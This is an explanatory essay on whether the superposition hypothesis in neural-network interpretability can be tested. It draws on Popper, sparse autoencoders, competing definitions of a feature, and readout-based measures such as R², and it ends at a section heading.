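# Can the superposition hypothesis about neural networks be tested?

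## Superposition, interference and what makes a claim testable

According to the superposition hypothesis, one layer of a neural network can represent many more properties of its input than the layer has numbers, because the properties share those numbers and only a few are present at any one time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, adopted the idea to explain why single units inside a network are so often hard to interpret. They then built one of their main families of tools on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

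Critics argue that almost any set of activations can be described in terms of superposed features, so the hypothesis rules nothing out. They consider this a more basic problem than missing evidence. Judging this objection requires some geometry and a little philosophy of science.

### Neurons, features and directions

For each input, a layer of a neural network produces a list of m numbers, called its activation vector, which one can picture as an arrow in m-dimensional space. Many layers then apply a simple function to each number separately, and researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for the individual numbers in such layers. A common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

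Some neurons track a single property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which gave the hypothesis its standard form, cites neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

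Perhaps, then, the neuron is the wrong unit. Researchers call the properties or variables that a network represents its features, though they disagree about how to define the word exactly. In a linear representation each feature i has a direction w of its own, and the activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value f:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The classic evidence comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language systems assign to words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

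A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. Superposition uses this extra room to represent n features in m dimensions, with n larger than m, along directions that overlap but still allow the features' values to be recovered. The idea is older than the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who trace it to work by Arora and colleagues suggesting that the vector for a word with several meanings is a superposition of one vector per meaning.

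### Five features in two dimensions

A small example shows how the overlap causes interference. A layer with only two numbers represents five features, whose directions are arrows of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, 72 degrees apart. A readout maps the activation vector back to a feature's value. The simplest readout is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. The table gives the readouts in two situations.

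| Feature | Readout when only feature 1 is active | Readout when features 1 and 3 are active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

In the middle column, the reading for feature 1 is correct, but its two neighbours each have a reading of 0.31 although neither is active. This false signal is called interference. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero without lowering the true one. If 0.31 is first subtracted from every reading, the two false positives also disappear, but the true reading falls from 1 to 0.69. Longer arrows can partly make up for this drop.

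The interference is worse in the right-hand column, where features 1 and 3 are both active but feature 2, which is off, has the highest reading. No other readout can fix this, because arrows 1 and 3 add up to exactly the vector that feature 2 would produce alone at a strength of 0.62, so both cases give the same two numbers. The scheme is workable when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, because such overlaps are then rare. If each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the rest, two or more are active together on about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

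How much a layer can hold depends on the readout as well as on the feature directions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, two sparse features in a single dimension. A readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer, while a linear readout can account for at most half of the variation in each. They therefore test separately whether directions overlap and whether the feature values can be recovered.

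### The toy model of 2022

In the original work, training produced the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compressed these n values into a layer of m numbers, with m smaller than n. It then reconstructed them using the same directions for the readout, an adjustable constant for each feature and a ReLU at the end. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Without the ReLU, the network always gave the m most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest, because in a linear network the interference from an extra feature outweighs the gain from representing it. With the ReLU, the outcome depended on sparsity. For five features in two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs again represented only two features,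 at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and with 80 in 20, behaved in much the same way.

Because the experimenters had made the features themselves, they knew what the network had to store, and superposition in this case was a fact about the network rather than just a convenient way to describe it. Nobody has a complete list of the features for a network trained on real text or images. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and their open questions included whether there is a statistical test for superposition. Their best argument that the toy model resembled real networks was that it fitted what people had seen of polysemantic neurons. In the image classifier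 InceptionV1, for instance, later layers contain more of these neurons and plausibly represent rarer features. The fit is reasonable, but it is mostly to observations that researchers had already made.

### Sparse autoencoders

To recover the features that real networks may hold in superposition, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, on the activation vectors of the network under study. Its first half multiplies the activation vector by a learned matrix, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, which yields a long list of numbers called latents. Its second half multiplies each latent by a learned direction, called its atom, and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector. Training penalises the rebuilding error and also the total size of the latents, which keeps most latents at zero on any given input. The atoms form an overcomplete dictionary, one with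 more directions than the activation space has dimensions.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial language model from Anthropic, with up to 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to both written mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Raising or lowering latents by hand changed the model's output in ways that matched their apparent meaning.

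People took this as support because superposition implies that a large dictionary, used sparsely, should rebuild the activations, and such dictionaries did so fairly well with atoms that made sense. But some of that success came from the design of the method. The researchers choose the number of latents before training, and the penalty forces the latents to be sparse, so neither "34 million" nor "fewer than 300" is a count of anything in Claude. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. The remaining evidence is that the latents are interpretable and that changing them changes behaviour, but Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Templeton and colleagues present the method as the natural one for someone who already believes the hypothesis, and concede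 that they have no rigorous way to check whether the latents capture the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a description added afterwards, although similar features in different models inclined them somewhat towards the first view.

### What a test requires

Karl Popper gave the best-known answer to what makes a claim testable. He held that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts his favourite contrast, between a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one. Psychoanalysts could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation, so no behaviour could count against their theory. Their followers saw this as a strength, but Popper saw it as a weakness. Critics of the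 superposition hypothesis have much the same worry, that no observation could count against it.

How a claim can be tested depends on its logical form. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, compared natural laws to prohibitions. The conservation of energy amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine", and a single working machine would refute it. A single white raven would prove the claim "there are white ravens", but no number of black ones would refute it, because nobody can search everywhere.

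"Some neural network represents features in superposition" is an existential claim, so a single example proves it, and the toy model is one. Failing to find superposition in some other network could not have shown the claim false. A claim about one particular layer, such as the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, is also hard to refute, even though the model's owners can measure that layer. It asserts that there is a set of features, more numerous than the layer's dimensions, whose values can be recovered from overlapping directions. A researcher who fails to find such a set has not shown that there is none, because there are as many candidate features as there are possible functions of the input. If any function may count as a feature, finding such a set may also be too easy to mean much.

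However, an existential claim can become testable when a surrounding theory gives it more content. Popper's example is the claim that hafnium, element 72, exists. Attempts to find hafnium failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from a theory of the atom, so chemists knew what to look for. The superposition hypothesis could become testable in the same way, through a theory that specifies in advance what the features are, how much interference they should cause and where that interference should appear.

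Such a theory brings a difficulty of its own, which philosophers name after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out, a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, about the instruments, for example, or about other objects nearby. When a prediction fails, something in the bundle is wrong, but the failure does not identify which part. Astronomers whose calculations missed the orbit of Uranus kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and so found Neptune. They tried the same move for Mercury, with a planet they called Vulcan, and there was no Vulcan. Popper accepted rescues of the first kind provided that the new assumption led to new predictions that could fail, and objected to those that merely absorbed the bad result. (Imre Lakatos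 later made such rescues the basis for judging whole research programmes.)

Suppose someone uses superposition to predict that turning up feature A will put a false signal of a certain size on feature B. The prediction assumes that A and B are features the network uses, that the sparse autoencoder has found their directions, and that later layers read B in roughly the way a dot product would. It also assumes something about how often A and B occur together. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions, while features that always occurred together were at right angles or, when space ran short, side by side. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that interference between correlated features can be constructive, helping to rebuild the input instead of only adding noise to filter out. A researcher who expected harmful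 interference and found the helpful kind could reject the assumption that the features were independent and keep the superposition hypothesis. The revised assumption might be right or wrong, and researchers can tell only if it predicts something new.

A successful prediction can also mislead, since the same result may support a rival hypothesis equally well. A discriminating prediction is more useful because its outcome is likely if the hypothesis is true and unlikely if its rivals are. During the eclipse of 1919, for example, Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun shifts the apparent positions of stars. Einstein's theory and Newton's gave different figures, so at most one of them could be right. Duhem would have objected that even this tests two bundles of assumptions rather than two bare hypotheses, so it is safer to treat discrimination as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how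 far the ratio between the result's probability under superposition and its probability under the rival departs from 1. It helps to estimate these probabilities before running the test. Popper insisted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes, that investigators agree on what would count as a refutation before they look.

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition by this standard. Suppose one feature raises the activations of two neurons equally, while a second feature raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Both neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both features. Yet the two feature directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and there are no more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that a rotation can make clean neurons polysemantic while keeping the features at right angles.

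The simplest network without superposition would have one neuron per feature, so listing its neurons would list its features. The rotated network has no superposition either, but its neurons look as muddled as those that prompted the hypothesis. Someone could train a sparse autoencoder with a hundred thousand latents on either network. Both networks differ from one with superposition in that switching on one feature leaves the readouts of all the others unchanged. But checking this requires knowing what the features are, which nobody does for a real network. What would a network without superposition look like to someone who has only its activations, weights and behaviour?

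## Weak and strong versions of the hypothesis

Researchers use the word "superposition" for at least five different claims, and whether the hypothesis can be tested depends on which one is meant. Researchers have already proved the weakest of these using toy models. The strongest cover everything that happens in a layer, so a single clear exception would refute them. The table lists five claims, roughly from weakest to strongest, and gives each a short name.

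| Name | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | A network can store more features than a layer has dimensions and still recover their values. | Training never produces such a network, even on data designed to encourage it. |
| 2. Existence | Some layers of some networks trained on real data do this. | Almost nothing, unless someone names the features beforehand. |
| 3. Explanation | Superposition is the reason neurons are polysemantic. | Neurons are polysemantic in networks with no more features than dimensions. |
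| 4. Coverage | Nearly all of a layer's activity is a sparse sum of feature directions. | The network uses some part of the activity that no such sum captures. |
| 5. Meaning | Each of those directions has one meaning that a person can grasp. | The network uses a direction that has no such meaning. |

The ranking is rough because a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, if a layer's activations were sparse sums of feature directions, but there were no more directions than dimensions, the coverage claim would hold and the existence claim would not.

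### Possibility and existence

In 2022, the claim that superposition is possible could still have failed. Elhage and colleagues wrote that one could comfortably dismiss the superposition hypothesis if networks proved unable to represent more features than they have neurons, and the behaviour of purely linear networks suggested that this might be the case. But their toy networks did represent more features than they had neurons. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the main experiments and added that the conditions for superposition look quite different when other functions replace the ReLU, so how much superposition occurs depends on details of the design.

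The existence claim, about networks trained on real data, is as hard to refute as Popper's claim about white ravens. It may also have needed no evidence. In the discussion under *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a post about the Alignment Research Center, one researcher listed "strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition" among the field's achievements. Another reader objected that the evidence supports two plainer claims, that neurons do not each do a single thing and that the residual stream (the list of numbers that every layer of a transformer, the usual type of language model, reads from and adds to) represents more things than it has dimensions. The objector thought that people would have predicted both without looking at a model, and that transformers could not work if each dimension represented only one thing. Interpretability researchers had raised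 the idea that a neuron might stand for one thing, so rejecting it only brought people back to what they would have assumed anyway.

The objection is strong. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 768 dimensions in its residual stream and must distinguish 50,257 tokens. If "things" is defined generously enough to include each token, we know before examining the model that it represents more things than it has dimensions, so confirming this does little to discriminate between theories. The objection does not apply to more specific predictions, such as how much two given features should interfere with each other, because nobody knew those values in advance.

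The first researcher largely agreed, and now claimed only that sparse autoencoders had shown features to be sparse. Forcing sparsity gives directions that people find easier to understand than those from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. This surprised the researcher, who had expected principal component analysis to do well at least on the most important features. The objector accepted that the result was not entirely predictable, but replied that each latent covers a tiny fraction of what the model does, so principal component analysis might still explain more for the same human effort. The first researcher had initially presented the autoencoder results as strong evidence for superposition, but now treated them as evidence for sparsity, which makes superposition workable but can exist without it. The first researcher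 was also far from certain that superposition would appear at all in a truly basic breakdown of a network's computation.

Naming the features beforehand would make the existence claim riskier. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, propose something similar for a closely related idea. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions, and Lee and colleagues want researchers to state it for one feature at a time. They fix a model, a layer, a feature, a set of inputs and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

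average of ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation vector for input x, y(x) is the feature's true value and ℓ measures the error of the readout. Whether the network uses the feature is a separate question for them, which a researcher answers by changing the representation and checking that the output changes to match.

A similar test of superposition would start with a list of more features than the layer has dimensions and an error tolerance for each. Almost any rare feature would pass if the test measured plain accuracy, because a readout that always outputs "off" is right 99.9% of the time for a feature that is active on one input in a thousand. The list could fail under a stricter measure, but this would refute only the claim about that list, and someone could still propose another.

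### Superposition as an explanation

Elhage and colleagues offered superposition as "one explanation" of polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. This claim is riskier than the claim that superposition exists, because it requires both that the network has more features than neurons and that this excess causes the polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues cite a case against it, in which Lecomte and colleagues found polysemantic neurons in networks with no more features than neurons.

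That result refutes the claim that superposition is the only cause. It leaves open whether superposition is the main cause in large language models. Settling that would require estimating how much each cause contributes in a network whose features nobody can list.

### From some features to all of them

The coverage claim needs a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, with pointing out in 2024 that the usual wording can mean either that networks represent some of their features as directions (the weak reading) or that they represent all of them that way (the strong reading). Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and report that the strong version is already known to be false for some models. As evidence for the weak version, they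 cite the success of linear probes (simple readouts trained to detect a chosen property), of steering (adding a direction to the activations to change behaviour) and of sparse autoencoders in finding latents that seem to make sense.

Smith thinks the weak version has good empirical support and the strong one does not, because no number of confirmed examples shows that everything else works the same way. Smith wrote, in stating the weak version, that networks represent "many" variables as directions. In a later comment, Smith admitted that this went a little further than the evidence, which shows for certain only that networks represent at least one variable this way.

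The survey by Lee and colleagues includes cases that support Smith's view. Word vectors from a system called GloVe solved 75% of the problems in one set of king-and-queen analogies, but fewer than 30% in a larger set. In two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear map from a country to its capital but none from a company to its chief executive, so testing only capitals would have led to the wrong conclusion about executives. Earlier work had found the same split, even though the models had learned both kinds of fact well. The difference seems to depend on how often the two names occur together in the training text.

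The best-known possible counterexamples to the strong version are features such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers. But the version it rejects also requires the directions to be universal, scalable and disentangled, and these extra conditions make it easier to reject.

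A counterexample also depends on having picked the right feature. Researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The probes told black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear representation. Probes trained instead to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. The weak version is even harder to refute because it covers only some features. Lee and colleagues imagine its defender answering any exception with "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!"

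### How much of a layer the features cover

Coverage is a matter of degree, so researchers can try to measure it. They look at the share of variance in a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs, and at how the model's performance changes when the reconstructions replace the original activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, using reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. For the much smaller GPT-2, they report that performance fell by 10% or 40%, depending on the data used to train the autoencoder.

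These large losses have two possible causes. Much of the activity may not be a sparse sum of directions, or it may be one for which the dictionary has too few atoms. Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that many features are missing. A dictionary of 13 million latents had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, yet Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, so Olah estimated that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found. Some features, which he compared to dark matter, could be so rare that no one will ever find them.

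If Olah is right, coverage is much harder to refute than a universal claim should be, because its defenders can attribute any shortfall to features too rare to detect. One finding slightly weakens this defense. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a linear formula can predict much of the reconstruction error from the original activation vector. The error therefore has structure, so the autoencoders may be missing something systematic as well as features for rarely mentioned places and people. A better training method might still recover the systematic part as ordinary features.

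### Tacit representation

Smith's objection to the coffee-shop argument is more fundamental. Going from "the model can answer questions about this café" to "the model has a direction for this café" assumes that a network can only know something by having an explicit item that stands for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett criticized the same assumption in the study of the human mind. A spreadsheet cell represents a sum of money explicitly, because one can point to the cell. Dennett argued that a system can also represent a rule or fact tacitly, through what it is disposed to do, without any part that stands for it.

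Chess shows why some knowledge has to be tacit. A player choosing a legal move probably has some inner picture of the board, but then has to find a legal move on that inner board, which is the same problem again. Looking up an explicit rule for how knights move only postpones the problem, because something has to apply the rule. At some point, some machinery must move the knight correctly without consulting a rule. Smith's other chess example is AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it chooses one move over another because of a search two hundred moves deep, there may be no place inside it where one could read the reason.

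AlphaZero's search is conventional code wrapped around a network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model. So the example shows that a system can be very good at something without explicit reasons, but not how often language models work like this.

Tacit representation also weakens the coverage claim less than it weakens a conclusion people draw from it, that a complete list of features would be a complete account of the network. A layer's activity could consist entirely of a sparse sum of directions while much of the network's skill lay in how its weights turn one sum into the next, which a list of features would leave out. The estimate of a hundred times more features would lose support too, since the model might produce the name of a café without having a direction for that café.

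### One meaning per direction

Smith treats the claim about meaning as a separate assumption, and probably the least necessary one. Suppose a program repeats a step ten times and counts the repetitions. The counter has an exact role in the computation but matches nothing in the program's input or output. A network could have a direction for a variable like that. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but for a counter those texts might have nothing in common. Researchers would first have to understand the procedure that uses the counter in order to understand the latent.

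The counter is hypothetical, but Smith also describes a milder, real case. In some small language models, certain latents helped mark nouns as singular or plural, but the texts that activated them most strongly suggested that many had a narrower function. Someone relying on those texts alone would have misjudged what the latents did in the sentences Smith studied. The word "one" is also difficult to apply, because a direction for dogs could have a single meaning or be a blend of greyhounds, poodles and other breeds, and English has no fixed list of simple concepts to settle this.

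The claim that every direction has some meaning is universal, so one meaningless direction would refute it. But to show that a direction has no meaning, one would have to rule out every meaning anyone might propose. In practice researchers need a standard set in advance, for example that a short description must predict when the latent activates on new text. Even then, a latent that fails the test is ambiguous evidence. The network may be using a direction that people cannot understand, which would count against the meaning claim but not against coverage. Or the direction may be a by-product of the autoencoder, which would count against neither. Readers who discussed Smith's argument doubted that current methods could tell an incomprehensible feature from an absent one. Smith answered that a mechanism with a clear function that nobody could describe in terms of directions would be good evidence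 against coverage.

### Do researchers use weak evidence for strong claims?

Critics suspect that people collect evidence for a weak version of the hypothesis and then rely on a strong one. Some published definitions make this easy to do. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that "features are encoded linearly in the representation space of the model", without specifying whether this means some features or all of them. It then cites individual directions, such as one for sentiment, as support, and circular features as a contradiction. But individual directions can establish only the weak version, that some features are encoded linearly, while circular features contradict only the strong version, that all are. The definition obscures this difference. The review does call for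 further research to validate or refute the hypothesis.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) begins its definition with "Features are directions in activation space", then weakens this to the claim that networks "frequently" represent high-level features that way. It acknowledges a convincing case of a nonlinear representation but concludes that the evidence largely supports the hypothesis in many contexts. The weaker claim may well be true, but nobody has a complete list of features with which to check how often it holds.

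In the founding paper, Elhage and colleagues hypothesised more cautiously that linear representations are "widespread", and that real networks are only "in some sense" noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones. Their plans, however, require the strong version. They hoped to become confident that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, and saw the ability "to identify and enumerate over all features" as a promising tool for this. The list of features would have to cover nearly everything the network does and be readable by a person, so knowing only that some features are directions would not help.

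Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between evidence and use across the literature. In their survey, eleven papers offer examples supporting the linear representation hypothesis, six offer counterexamples and two test it statistically, while nearly forty assume it to justify a method. The justification does not always fit the method, because the main theoretical arguments that training should produce linear structure apply only to a network's last layer, and researchers mostly use probes and steering in the middle layers, where they work best.

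The usual reply is that hardly anyone holds the strong version outright, and there is good evidence for this. Sharkey and about thirty colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote that it was unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful". Smith took Olah's estimate of missing features as a sign that people do hold the strong view, but in the same update Olah was "not at all confident" that any of its definitions would last. Olah also wrote that finding that features don't add and scale the way vectors do would send Anthropic's researchers "back to the drawing board". Smith conceded that many researchers have nuanced views, and later judged that the strong view had been very common in 2024 but had since lost much of its following.

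Smith responds that a method can depend on an assumption its users would reject if asked. Someone who ranks latents by how readable their top examples are assumes that a good latent has a readable meaning. Someone who expects a long enough catalogue to ensure safety also assumes coverage. Smith seems to be right, but the point applies much more to some uses of sparse autoencoders than to others. A researcher who wants to find one direction that tracks deception, and to check what happens when it changes, needs only the weak version and, if the directions overlap, superposition. Anyone who wants to certify that a model has no such representation needs the coverage claim, for which there is much less evidence.

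## What counts as a feature and how features could be counted

The claim that a particular layer has more features than dimensions compares two numbers. Anyone with access to the network can look up the number of dimensions, but the number of features depends on what counts as a feature. Until "feature" is defined, the claim is neither true nor false.

### Three definitions of a feature

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and were not fully happy with any of them. The most permissive one counts any function of the input as a feature. Every layer then has more features than dimensions, whatever the network has learned. Suppose a layer with two dimensions holds two unrelated quantities, a and b, one in each dimension. Their sum is also a function of the input, so it is a third feature, and the activation vector is a sum of three overlapping directions:

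(a, b) = a·(2/3, −1/3) + b·(−1/3, 2/3) + (a + b)·(1/3, 1/3)

A linear readout recovers a, b and a + b without error. It can also recover a − b, 2a + b and any other weighted sum of a and b, so if every such sum counts as a feature, superposition follows from arithmetic alone. Elhage and colleagues similarly objected that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in some important sense, while cat + car and cat − car look like mixtures of features.

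A narrower definition counts only properties that people can understand. Elhage and colleagues give a quick argument that there are more of these than neurons: large language models contain information about people who are only slightly famous, and presumably about more such people than they have neurons. Smith disputes the argument's assumption that a model must have a feature for each person it has information about. The definition also makes the count depend on human understanding. If AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on a chemical structure that no chemist had noticed, the structure would become a feature once someone understood it, even though the network had not changed.

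Elhage and colleagues had another definition in mind, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in many kinds of vision models above a certain size. They admit that this definition is "slightly circular", and the circularity is most serious for features in superposition, which have no neuron of their own in the network under study. To count such a feature, a researcher has to believe that some larger network would give it one, and the main reason to believe this is the theory of superposition, which says that features share dimensions because the network has too few.

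Observation can hardly correct the belief that a large enough network would give a feature its own neuron. If a larger network still mixes the feature with others, it may not have been large enough, and Elhage and colleagues' own results suggested that networks of any size can keep a large fraction of their features in superposition. They concede in a footnote that their definition does not help with features that researchers have only hypothesised or have seen only in superposition. They also warn against settling on a definition too early, which is sensible in a young field but leaves researchers with nothing definite to count.

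### Features that a readout can recover

A more recent approach doesn't try to say what a feature is. It starts from a list of features that someone has supplied, and asks whether the layer holds that list in superposition. Elhage and colleagues had a purely geometric test for this, which a representation passes if some of its feature directions are combinations of the others. That test ignores whether anything can get the features' values back out. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* adds this requirement. It calls a set of features superposed if two conditions hold:

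- Each feature's direction overlaps with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, meaning that their dot product is not zero.
- A single readout recovers every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

R² measures how much of a feature's variation the readout accounts for:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the readout) / (variance of the feature)

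A perfect readout has an R² of 1, and one that always outputs the feature's average has an R² of 0. A readout that always outputs "off" for a rare feature has high accuracy but an R² of about 0.

The definition applies only to a given list of features. Once we also fix the tolerance, the range of inputs and the kind of readout, it determines whether that list passes. It doesn't determine which lists to take seriously. For example, the list a, b, a + b easily passes both conditions in a layer that everyone would say holds only two features.

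### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues show how much these choices matter with the smallest possible case, a layer with a single number h. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), independently of each other. The layer stores them in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU readout estimates f₁ as h and f₂ as −h, and changes negative estimates to zero.

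| f₁ | f₂ | h | Readout of f₁ | Readout of f₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p² |

The readout fails only when both features are on, because they cancel out and the layer looks empty. Each feature's average squared error is therefore p². Its variance is p(1 − p), which gives

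R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.75 when each feature is on 20% of the time, 0.89 at 10% and 0.99 at 1%, and it approaches 1 as features become rarer.

A linear readout can only scale h and add a constant, so its best R² equals the squared correlation between f₁ and h. If each feature has variance v, then h has variance 2v and its covariance with f₁ is v, so the squared correlation is v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2 for every p. The best linear estimate of f₁ rises by half a unit when f₁ comes on and falls by half a unit when f₂ does. Making the features rarer doesn't raise R², because the squared error shrinks in proportion to the feature's variance.

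With a tolerance of 0.05 and a ReLU readout, the two features are in superposition if each is on less than about 4.8% of the time. If each is on 10% of the time, they are not in superposition, even though their directions haven't changed. With linear readouts, they are never in superposition.

R² is also only one of several standards in use. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish three meanings of "linearly represented" alone. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, ask only that the readout identify which features are active. Suppose that the two features in the example are rare and never on together. The verdict then depends on the standard:

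| Standard | Does h = f₁ − f₂ meet it? |
|---|---|
| A threshold on a linear readout separates "on" from "off" | Yes |
| A linear readout is within 0.1 of the true value on every input | No, the largest error is at least 0.25 |
| A linear readout has an R² of at least 0.95 | No, the best is about 0.5 |
| A ReLU readout has an R² of at least 0.95 | Yes, it is exact |
| The readout identifies exactly which features are active | Yes |

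Ivanitskiy and colleagues also illustrate a drawback of assuming sparsity. They represent red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, at a third of full strength, then has the same vector as a salmon that combines full red with two thirds of full green and two thirds of full blue. If no colour may contain more than two primaries, each vector stands for only one colour, but the scheme then excludes white and salmon, which contain all three.

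### The limit on linear readouts

The value of one half in the example illustrates a general rule that the best linear R² values of uncorrelated features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions. The proof takes four steps.

1. Replace the layer's m numbers with linear combinations of them, u₁ to uₘ, that are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. (Fewer than m will do if some of the numbers are redundant.) Any linear readout of the old numbers is also a linear readout of the new ones.
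2. Because the u's are uncorrelated, the best linear R² for a feature is the sum of its squared correlations with u₁, u₂ and so on.
3. Write these squared correlations in a grid, with a row for each feature and a column for each u. Each row adds up to one feature's R². Because the features are uncorrelated too, each column adds up to the R² for predicting that u from all the features together, which cannot exceed 1.
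4. There are at most m columns, so the whole grid adds up to at most m.

Shi and colleagues give an equivalent result. If n features each have variance σ², the total squared error of any linear readout of them is at least σ²(n − m).

In the one-dimensional example, the two R² values of one half add up to exactly 1. For five uncorrelated features in two dimensions, the average linear R² cannot exceed 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.05, a linear readout can recover at most 105 uncorrelated features from a 100-dimensional layer, since 105 × 0.95 is just under 100. Recovering more uncorrelated features at the same tolerance requires a nonlinear readout. If linear probes for 200 properties in such a layer all reach an R² of 0.95, the properties must be correlated.

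Correlated features can exceed this limit. For example, the features a, b and a + b have linear R² values that add up to 3 in a layer of two dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls this linear superposition, and shows that a linear readout can recover all the features perfectly if they vary in no more than m independent ways. In one experiment, a small network with a ReLU readout was trained to store 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a purely linear network would. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite directions, as in h = f₁ − f₂, and relied on the ReLU.

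The paper accepts that principal component analysis becomes a form of superposition on this view. A sceptic could reply that twelve features that vary in only two independent ways are really two features. The definition can't settle this dispute, because it takes the list of features as given.

The limit is also less informative about rare features, because a linear readout can detect one perfectly and still have a low R². Suppose a feature is 1 on one in a thousand inputs and 0 on the rest, and a readout is off by 0.1 on every input. The squared error is 0.01, ten times the feature's variance, so R² is about −9. Yet thresholding the same readout at 0.5 detects the feature perfectly. Shi and colleagues report that if only a small, fixed number of features are active at once, one linear map can read exponentially many features to within a small error on every input. This is consistent with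 the limit, because a small error on every input does not guarantee a high R².

### Packing degree

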